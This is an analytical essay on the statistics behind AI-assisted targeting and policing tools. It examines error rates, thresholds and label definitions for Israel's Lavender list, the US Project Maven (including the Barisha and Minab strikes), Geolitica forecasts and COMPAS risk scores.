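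The denominator of the 0.16% rate also includes women, whom officers removed from the list, and small children. If a quarter of the population were adult men and all 3,700 errors were in that group, the system would have wrongly flagged one in 145 of the men who were not militants.

A sample of several hundred people leaves a wide margin of error. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. That range reflects only sampling error. Staff could also have been wrong about who was affiliated, and if they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

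Because staff sampled only flagged people, they learned nothing about the militants Lavender had missed. At 90% precision, 33,300 of the 37,000 flagged people belonged on the list. That would be 83% of all militants if Gaza had 40,000, but only 42% if it had 80,000. To measure sensitivity, staff would also have had to sample people below the threshold, which takes far more work because militants are rare in that group. If Lavender had missed 6,700 militants among more than two million unflagged people, a random sample of 300 would contain about one.

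### Lowering the threshold after the check

An army has a reason to lower the threshold when the classifier misses militants. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to produce more. He also said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number kept changing depending on where the army "set the bar".

This weakens the estimate of 3,700 errors. It multiplies an error rate from a list two weeks into the war by the length of the longest list, which may have had a lower threshold. If the score is any use, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be militants than those above it. The precision of the longer list is

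(n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ people were on the tested list with precision p₁, and a lower threshold adds n₂ people with precision p₂. The check measured only p₁. Suppose, as an illustration, that the tested list had 20,000 people and the lower threshold added 17,000:

| Precision among the added people | Precision of the whole list | People wrongly on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3,700 |
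| 80% | 85% | 5,400 |
| 60% | 76% | 8,800 |
| 40% | 67% | 12,200 |

Even the second column can be too favorable. Officers lowered the threshold when they had run out of people above it, so on those days they chose from the people the lower threshold had added. If 60% of that group were militants, 40% of the people selected on those days would not have been, even though 76% of the people on the whole list were militants.

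The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes target officers as apparently content with an 80% probability that a person was a militant. That could have been the minimum for any one person, in which case the average for the list could have been higher, such as 90%. If 80% was the average, about 7,400 people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake.

The army could have settled this by checking another few hundred names from the added group. It also assumed that every woman Lavender flagged was an error, so the share of women on the list could serve as a rough warning sign. If that share rose when the threshold fell, errors among the men had probably risen too. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

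### Affiliation and the legal test

Hamas has governed Gaza as well as fought from it, so its employees can include police officers and rescue workers. The IDF says its test for attacking a person is whether they belong to an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or participate directly in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas, but the job alone doesn't meet that test.

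It is unclear which of these the checkers looked for. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", but later writes that the other 10% were not members of its military wing. If the checkers looked for membership in the military wing, the check came close to the legal test. If they looked for affiliation with Hamas, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were civilians. The check may also have counted some lawful targets as errors, because a fighter for Palestinian Islamic Jihad isn't affiliated with Hamas.

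Under the first reading, and leaving those fighters aside, precision for lawful targets is 90% × (1 − d), where d is the share of affiliated people on the list who were not lawful targets. The values of d in this table are illustrative, since nobody has published a real figure.

| Share of affiliated people who were not lawful targets | Precision for lawful targets | People on a list of 37,000 who were not lawful targets |
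|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 3,700 |
| 10% | 81% | 7,030 |
| 25% | 67.5% | 12,025 |
| 50% | 45% | 20,350 |

A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the uncertainty is about the label. If a quarter of the affiliated people were civilians, mislabeling them would add more than 8,000 errors, while sampling uncertainty could add about 1,400.

One officer thought the category had no clear boundary. He asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary is an operative, or someone who used to be a member. B. said the army sometimes used a broader definition, and that Lavender then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because they didn't really endanger soldiers.

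Broadening the definition of an operative can make a system look more accurate. Once rescue workers count as operatives, a check using that definition scores every flagged rescue worker as correct, so measured precision can rise even as the list includes more people who have no part in the fighting. If the threshold were lowered instead, a new check using the original definition would at least reveal the additional errors.

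The loose definition had reportedly entered the training data too. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that its examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defense workers. He objected that this would affect more than those workers. Their phone use resembles that of ordinary civilians, so a system that learns from it will also give higher scores to civilians with no connection to Hamas. At the threshold the army tested, the manual check should have identified such civilians as errors. But it would not have counted flagged civil defense workers as errors if the checkers used the trainers' definition.

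### Which steps the check covered

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides targeting with such software into stages and argues that an army must take feasible precautions at each one. Wolf uses Lavender as an example but does not assert that the army used it as reported. The last column of the table below compares the stages with the check the officers described.

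| Stage | What the army decides | Covered by the 90% check? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which groups of people it may lawfully attack | No |
| Choice of method | Whether people, software or both sort individuals into those groups | Only in part: no reported comparison with officers working by hand |
| Choice of features | Which signs stand in for membership, and how many of them are enough | Yes, for one set of features and one threshold |
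| Classification | Whether this person is a target; the software proposes and an operator confirms or rejects | The software's proposal only |
| Identification and location | Whether the person at this address is the one on the list | No |

Militants in Gaza don't wear distinctive uniforms, so Lavender had to rely on what Wolf calls composite proxy features, signs that are each weak evidence of membership but together are strong evidence. Wolf's first precaution at this stage is to measure how often a given combination is wrong. The reported check did this, and it is the strongest part of the army's procedure as the officers described it.

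How much human review helps depends on what Wolf calls the detection rate, the share of the software's false positives that the reviewer catches. If analysts caught half of them and rejected no real militants, precision would rise from 90% to about 95%, and errors would fall from 3,700 to 1,850. The army's account would imply roughly this result if its analysts did the thorough review it describes. A reviewer who checks only that the target is male catches none of the wrongly flagged men.

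The check also came too early to catch errors in locating the person. B. thought that most of Lavender's mistakes came from mix-ups over phones, as when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. If the list is right about 90% of people and the tracking software finds the right man 90% of the time (an invented figure), only 81% of strikes are aimed at someone who belongs on the list. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

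Wolf's analysis mistakenly uses "rate of false positives" for two different measures. In the discussion of methods, it means the usual false positive rate, the share of non-targets who are flagged. In the discussion of features and thresholds, it means the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are non-targets. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every feature are targets with 99% probability, and half of all targets show every feature. Wolf gives the rate of false positives as one in 100, which is the false discovery rate. In a population like Gaza's with 40,000 militants, flagging everyone who shows every feature would flag 20,000 militants and about 200 civilians, so the false positive rate would be about one in 11,000.

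The distinction affects Wolf's legal argument, which weighs the civilians a precaution would spare against the military disadvantage it would cause. A commander who mistook Lavender's 10% for a false positive rate would expect 226,000 wrongly flagged civilians, about six times the 37,000 people on the list. One who mistook 0.16% for the share of wrong names would expect only about 60 errors on the list. Either commander could misjudge which precautions were justified.

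### The case for trusting the score

Some of the officers defended the system. B., who like all his colleagues had lost people in the October 7 attack, said he trusted statistics far more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He said the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier".

This argument is serious because grief and anger can distort an officer's judgment of who is an enemy. Lavender also had a measured error rate, while Abraham's sources mention none for officers working by hand. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why a method using AI should produce more false positives than one without it. If grieving officers would have been wrong about 20% of the people they picked, a system wrong about 10% would halve the errors among the same number of targets. The Jerusalem Post reported a related claim by the army, which told the Washington Post that its AI tools, speaking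 generally, "raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Another officer argued that there is no time in war to build a case against every junior militant, so an army has to accept some margin of error.

The comparison requires an error rate for the officers, though, and the same number of targets. The sources say that number rose from dozens to tens of thousands. If officers picked 100 people by hand and were wrong about 20% of them, they would list 20 people by mistake, compared with 3,700 for Lavender. Ben Daniel (2026) makes this objection in the +972 essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that a more precise system creates the conditions for far more attacks. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets in Gaza, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. That count isn't limited to people marked by Lavender, so it supports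 the general point better than any claim about this system.

Only the ranking was done without emotion. People who had lived through October 7 chose the threshold, widened the definition of a militant and decided how many bystanders they could kill. B. called the early atmosphere "painful and vindictive". Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed.

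Human Rights Watch (2026) objects to replacing the judgments that the laws of war require with statistical inference. One officer described a rule that let officers go ahead without knowing whether the machine was right about a person, because "statistically it's fine". An average is a sensible guide when nothing more is available about the individual, but the army held the raw intelligence and had told officers they didn't have to look at it. How much checking the duty to verify targets requires depends on what is feasible in war. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly five days for 100 officers working twelve-hour shifts.

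## Project Maven: detecting targets and counting civilian deaths

Project Maven is a US military program that uses AI to find possible targets. Its software marks people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite photographs, and military staff use the marks when deciding what to watch or attack. Unlike Lavender's scores, most of these marks are easy to check, since anyone looking at the picture can usually tell whether it shows a vehicle. But soldiers need to know whether it is an enemy vehicle, and the publicly available accuracy figures don't measure that.

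### From drone video to target list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). According to Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, the idea won approval after a demonstration in which software put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

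In December 2017 the team sent its first algorithms to an airbase in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the software judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and that it marked everything it could. The operators soon stopped using it. They tried again after the project sent a specialist to work beside them, and during a live raid the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Kraus writes that more than half of its detections were wrong.

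The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts these detections on a map with other intelligence and can suggest targets and weapons. On one day during the war in Ukraine, an American corps used it to pass 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians. The system's developers counted six points in a targeting cycle where a person acts, and Manson found that computers were replacing people at three of them. A commander still decides whether to strike. One officer described accepting the algorithm's results in quick succession.

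### What the accuracy figures measure

Defense One (2017) reported results from an early field trial. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats figures from Manson's book, and the Kyiv Independent repeats a comparison with soldiers that Bloomberg reported in 2024.

| Conditions | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Drone trial in the Middle East, first days, 2017 | People, cars, types of building | about 60% |
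| Same trial, just over a week later, after software updates | Same | about 80% |
| First models in new terrain with uncertain conditions | Detection | under 30%, at times under 10% |
| Various kinds of imagery, reported in 2024 | Tanks | about 60%; soldiers 84% |
| Snow, reported in 2024 | Tanks | 30% |

These figures are too old to use for judging the software of late 2026. Newer ones are hard to get because the Pentagon has for years exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests.

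The word "correct" also covers different measures. Identifying a tank 84% of the time sounds like sensitivity, the share of tanks that the soldiers recognized. The statement that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong is about the false discovery rate. Neither gives a false positive rate, which is hard even to define for this task. A camera crew can count the passers-by who are not on a watchlist, but nobody can count the places in a photograph where there is no tank. Testers can count false detections per square kilometer instead. Precision is then

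precision = (d × s) / (d × s + a)

where d is the number of tanks per square kilometer, s is the sensitivity and a is the number of false detections per square kilometer. Suppose the software finds 60% of tanks and makes one false detection in every ten square kilometers, an invented figure. On a test range with one tank per square kilometer, 86% of its detections are tanks. In a region with one tank per hundred square kilometers, 6% are.

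Even this correction works only if tanks look the same in both places, and in snow they didn't. The changed background halved sensitivity, regardless of the number of tanks. A Pentagon general quoted by IBTimes UK said that more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals can confuse the software in a new location, and that the team had to refine it in the first five days. The software reached 80% in the 2017 trial after such refinements, so that figure shows how well it could adapt to one place. The much lower figures from new terrain are a better guide to how it would perform in its first days at another location.

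### Vehicles and enemy vehicles

Suppose Maven marks 90% of the enemy vehicles on a road and the same percentage of the civilian ones. As a test for enemy vehicles, it has a sensitivity of 90% and, among vehicles, a false positive rate of 90%. A detection therefore doesn't change the odds that a vehicle is hostile. If 2% of the vehicles on the road belong to the enemy, 2% of the marked vehicles do too, and better image recognition won't change that share.

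A tank is easier to classify than a van because civilians don't drive tanks, although in Ukraine both armies use Soviet designs. Telling whether a van is friend or enemy depends entirely on evidence other than its appearance, such as how it moves, where it is going or other intelligence about the people inside.

### The van at Barisha

On October 26, 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were driving through the village, about 300 meters away. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports, citing Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed both friends and maimed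 Barakat.

Days later the operation's commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed", NPR (2023) reported. Barakat said the three had been working at an olive press and his friends were taking him home by the shortest route. Both accounts may describe the same movement, since a van going home through Barisha could also have been driving toward the soldiers.

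In a confidential review, the Pentagon called the men enemy combatants and the strikes necessary, Estrin (2023) reported for NPR. In 2019 a defense official cited initial reports that the van had fired on US helicopters, but another official wrote in a 2020 email obtained by NPR that no one had fired from it. The military then opened a second review to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, NPR reported. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of that review, Shabibi writes.

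| What counts as a true case | Who decides | Score for the detection |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle | Anyone watching the video | Correct |
| A vehicle carrying enemy combatants | The Pentagon's first review | Correct |
| A vehicle carrying enemy combatants | Barakat | False positive |

Judged by the first label, this was one of Maven's better results, because it found something people had overlooked. An engineer measuring sensitivity would have no reason to record a problem.

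Barakat and the military both have an interest in the verdict, and the military chose the reference standard. The military's first judgment of a strike can be wrong. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, it claimed there had been a secondary explosion, then later admitted this was untrue. Whether the law would excuse the Barisha attack if the men were civilians is a separate question.

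### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after, and The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below are figures from that analysis as reported by Bot Mutiny, and the last is calculated from them.

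| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes, and 19 to more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain, because only roughly 9 strikes did so in the first period and a little over 30 in the second. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two shares.

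The figures can't isolate the effect of the software, because the rules for strikes had changed too. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly gave parts of the country the legal status of an area of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), strikes there no longer required near certainty that they would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that the new rules let US Africa Command attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, while previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

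The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period combines about fifteen months under strict rules with nine under loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would hold the rules roughly constant but leave fewer strikes to compare. The "after" period is also mixed. Operators stopped using the software soon after it arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

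It isn't clear that an analyst should correct for the number of strikes, either. One of Maven's goals is to find more targets faster. If it succeeded, the software caused some of the additional strikes, and dividing deaths by strikes removes that effect. Deaths per strike is the right measure of how careful each attack was, but total deaths matter more to people living under the drones. However, the total also includes deaths from strikes that officers ordered only because the rules had changed.

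### Who counts as a civilian

The count of civilian deaths depends on the same disputed label as the count of hits: whether a person was a combatant or a civilian. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American action has killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007. US forces have confirmed five. Airwars relies on local reports that it grades as fair and on the military's own confirmations, and it may wrongly include some deaths. The military's figure may be low because the military counts more of the dead as combatants.

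Experts told The Intercept that the wider rules of 2017 made the second problem worse. When officers may attack anyone they deem a member of al-Shabaab, a loose definition of membership both permits a strike and makes it look successful afterward. The Intercept (2019) described a military assessment that classed one of the dead as a terrorist although he apparently wasn't "associated with al Shabaab". The assessment didn't explain what such an association means.

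Small changes in who is labeled a civilian have a large effect on the civilian total. Airwars also lists 3,192 to 4,877 militants reportedly killed. If 2% of them were really civilians, the civilian total would rise by 64 to 98, which could nearly double the lower estimate.

Outsiders now have less official information about civilian deaths. DeCamp (2026) writes in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*, for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By December 3, 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes that year.

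### The claim that AI spares civilians

Supporters argue that better detection saves lives. The military did not use Maven in the Kabul strike, and one member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians would have lived if the software had been deployed on drone feeds sooner. He blamed Google, which left the project after its employees protested. Another team member told Manson that he had seen a shot kill friendly troops in 2011, and that an algorithm would never have taken it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

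The mechanism is plausible because software can examine every frame and may notice a child whom a tired analyst has missed. But the team's two examples are guesses about what would have happened. The cases with a known outcome show only that Maven can find things people overlook. It found somebody hiding near American troops in Somalia and a van at Barisha that might otherwise have driven past. Detection spares civilians only if the software recognizes them as civilians and someone then calls off the strike.

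Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but this doesn't show that Maven increased it. Deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to offset the faster pace and keep total deaths at 25 over 153 strikes.

Better records would help settle the matter, but the military may not keep them. American airstrikes in Iraq killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, and a senior official later boasted that AI had helped identify the targets. When asked about this, US Central Command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

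### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and other reports said at least 120 children were killed. The United States had classified the site as a naval facility years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an intelligence analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Air Force Times reported that the school also had its own website.

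In the days after the strike, critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported later in March that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. They said analysts had missed changes in the images and public information about the school. A fixed site like this probably came from a target list the military had built over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school.

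In September, reports of the Pentagon's internal investigation added overreliance on AI to the causes, which also included flawed intelligence and old imagery, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), citing American media, reported that some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

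These accounts are compatible. Staff may have failed to update a record, the software may have passed it on, and the people reviewing the target may have relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was not designed to do. How much each failure contributed is still unclear. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the Pentagon's report was almost finished months ago, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that it would not appear before the November elections.

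Testing the software's accuracy on current, correctly labeled images can't reveal this kind of fault. Maven could recognize every building correctly and still recommend a school as a target if the database lists it as a naval facility. If the testers also used that database as their reference standard, they would score the recommendation as correct.

At the pace of this campaign, a small share of bad records is enough to cause disaster. Central Command said it hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. If, hypothetically, one record in 500 described a military site that had since become civilian, about two of those targets would be civilian sites. A random check of 300 records would more likely than not find none. To learn whether the system catches outdated records, testers would have to plant some among the good ones and count how many it flags.

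## Predictive policing: arrests as a stand-in for crime

Police forces use software to forecast where crimes will happen, and courts and prisons use risk scores to forecast who will reoffend. Checking these forecasts requires knowing which crimes took place, but nobody has a complete list, because many victims don't call the police and many offenders escape arrest. Evaluators therefore check forecasts about places against crime reports, and forecasts about people against later arrests. Both records depend partly on what the police did, and the police may have been acting on the forecast.

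### Geolitica in Plainfield

Geolitica, an American company called PredPol until 2021, sold police forces daily forecasts of where crimes were likely. Each forecast covered one type of crime, one police shift of about eleven hours and a square roughly 500 feet on a side. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes reported there between February and December 2018. A forecast counted as a hit if a reported crime matched its type, shift and place, with the squares slightly enlarged to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or less than 0.5%, were hits.

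Plainfield suited this test because its police hardly used the software. Geolitica argued that patrols deter crime, so if officers visit a square and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have worked. Officers entered only 129 of the squares during the forecast shift, which the department said was a coincidence. The Markup excluded those squares.

The 0.5% figure measures precision, which was bound to be low because the software made so many forecasts. It made 80 a day, while people reported just over one crime a day of the types it covered. If it had predicted all 336 of those crimes, only about 1.4% of its forecasts would have been hits, unless several matched the same crime. It predicted 34 of them, a sensitivity of 10%.

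A fair judgment also needs a comparison with other ways of choosing squares. The first four rows below come from The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). The last row gives the hit rate expected from squares placed at random across Plainfield's six square miles if crimes were spread evenly over the city and the day.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
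|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes the software foresaw | 20 | 8 |
| Forecasts that were hits | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hits expected from random squares | 0.05% | 0.04% |

The software predicted about twice as many burglaries as randomly chosen squares on the map would have, and about seven times as many robberies and assaults. The Markup's conclusion that it did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map" is therefore fair only for burglary.

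Random choice is a weak baseline because crime clusters and police chiefs don't patrol at random. A study in Seattle found that half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. A list of those blocks would have captured about 11 times as many incidents as a random list of the same length. That figure is generous because the worst blocks were picked in hindsight, but it suggests that the previous year's crime map might have done as well as Geolitica. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions.

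A fair test would give the software, last year's map and experienced officers the same number of squares for the same shifts, and count the crimes each predicted. It would also need patrol records. Of the 38 police forces The Markup asked, only Plainfield supplied more than a couple of days' worth. Unreported crime matters less here. Fewer than half of violent crimes are reported to the police, so the true hit rates are probably higher, but they would rise for every method unless one favored places where victims report a larger share of crimes.

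Geolitica did not respond to The Markup's findings and was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code.

### How patrols produce the records that direct them

Police usually learn of a robbery when the victim calls, and of drug possession when an officer finds the drugs. The number of possession records therefore depends on how many officers are looking and where.

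Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey to estimate drug use in each part of Oakland, California, and compared the estimates with drug arrests. Estimated rates of drug use were similar across the city, but arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly poor and non-white areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it selected those same areas. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were about equal for both groups.

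The study assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum explained in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Street dealing may be more concentrated than use, which could account for some of the gap. The Markup (2021) noted that Lum and Isaac had none of the forecasts the company had issued. The Plainfield forecasts didn't cover drug offenses.

If officers follow the forecasts, the records can drift further from the truth every month. Suppose software divides a police force's 1,000 monthly patrols between two districts in proportion to the crimes found in each the month before. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in district A and 11% in district B.

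1. In the first month each district gets 500 patrols, which find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B.
2. In the second month B therefore gets 524 patrols. This is the right number if patrols should be proportional to crime.
3. Those patrols find 58 crimes in B, while the 476 in A find 48. B now has 55% of the records, partly because it had more patrols, and the software sends it 55% of the next month's patrols.
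4. The same thing happens every month, and each time the ratio of B's records to A's grows by a tenth.

| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |

In month 25 the police record eleven times as many crimes in B as in A, although crime is only a tenth more common in B. The forecasts would also look accurate, since most recorded crimes happen where the software sent the patrols. If the districts had equal crime but B started with 60% of the patrols out of habit, B would keep accounting for 60% of recorded crimes, and nobody could discover the mistake from the records.

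*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a model like this eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference, if patrols are the only source of records. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. If the software kept all old records at equal weight, B would take thousands of years to reach three quarters of the patrols in this example. Software that stops using old records, as PredPol's did, can drift much faster. In simulations based on Oakland's drug figures, with 1% of the records expiring each day, the model ended up sending all patrols to one area that should have had 57% of them.

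The remedy is to adjust for the number of patrols. In month 13, dividing the 24 crimes by 242 patrols and the 83 crimes by 758 gives the true rates of 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues make this adjustment by discarding records. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the software ignores 90% of the crimes those patrols find.

Reports from victims also weaken the loop. If they had the same weight as crimes found on patrol, the paper's formula would end up sending 54% of patrols to district B, close to the correct 52%. So the danger is large for drug possession and fairly small for burglary, provided that victims report equally everywhere. But the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found in 2012 that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than white and richer ones to report a crime, so crime reports alone would make their neighborhoods look somewhat worse by comparison.

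Most of the evidence for feedback comes from models, because feedback can't occur where officers ignore the forecasts, as they did in Plainfield. The Markup examined arrest data from 11 police forces and found the same arrest rate in a forecast area whether or not Geolitica had predicted a crime there that day. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three forecasting methods in Baltimore. PredPol's method was generally the fairest across races and neighborhoods, but in most scenarios the gap between neighborhoods changed fastest under it, which suggests it is vulnerable to feedback.

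### The COMPAS dispute

Risk scores apply the same idea to people. COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a questionnaire and criminal records to rate a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed defendants scored in 2013 and 2014 to see whether police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and treated any score above 4 as a flag.

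| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant nearly the same for both groups, since about six in ten high-scoring defendants in each were rearrested. Both statements are correct. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, which matter to a defendant who won't reoffend, and Northpointe was comparing precision, which a judge needs to know when looking at a high score.

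Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal precision makes unequal error rates unavoidable when base rates differ. The argument only rearranges the formula for precision, p = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f), where b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. For every p correct flags there are 1 − p wrong ones, so the share of people wrongly flagged, (1 − b) × f, equals b × s × (1 − p) / p. Dividing both sides by 1 − b gives

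f = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × s

If two groups have the same p and s but different b, the first factor differs, so f must differ too. The only exceptions are the trivial cases where the classifier produces no false positives or catches nobody.

Suppose a score has 60% precision and 60% sensitivity in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are rearrested. The score flags 300 of them and 200 of the other 500, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 400 people are rearrested. The score flags 240 of them and 160 of the other 600, so its false positive rate is 27%.

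For COMPAS, the identity gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45% for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23% for white defendants. If both groups had the same base rate and nothing else changed, the gap of 21 percentage points would shrink to between 4 and 7 points, depending on which group's base rate they shared. Most of the gap ProPublica found therefore corresponds to the difference in rearrest rates.

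Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They asked for three things:

- In each group, a fraction z of the people given probability z should turn out to be cases.
- True cases should get the same average score in both groups.
- Non-cases should get the same average score in both groups.

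The first condition implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, b. If true cases average x₁ and non-cases average x₀, then b = b × x₁ + (1 − b) × x₀, which rearranges to b / (1 − b) = x₀ / (1 − x₁). Two groups with the same x₀ and x₁ must therefore have the same b, unless prediction is perfect (x₁ = 1 and x₀ = 0). The result covers human judgment as well as software, and the team showed that the same limit applies when the conditions are met only approximately.

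A court can still choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that equalizing the false positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%. Using a different threshold for each group would make the error rates more equal with a smaller loss of accuracy, but a high score would then mean something different for each group.

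The base rates in this dataset were also too high, which many researchers who reused the data had not noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica stopped collecting records in April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 2014 for a full two years. ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept 998 who did. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36%. The false positive rate stays the same because it uses only people without a new arrest, but precision falls from 61% to roughly 52% by the formula.

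### What a rearrest measures

The proofs hold for any label, but they take the base rates as given. Here the label is a new arrest, while a judge deciding on release wants to know about new crimes. Chouldechova pointed out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people counted as false positives may have reoffended without getting caught.

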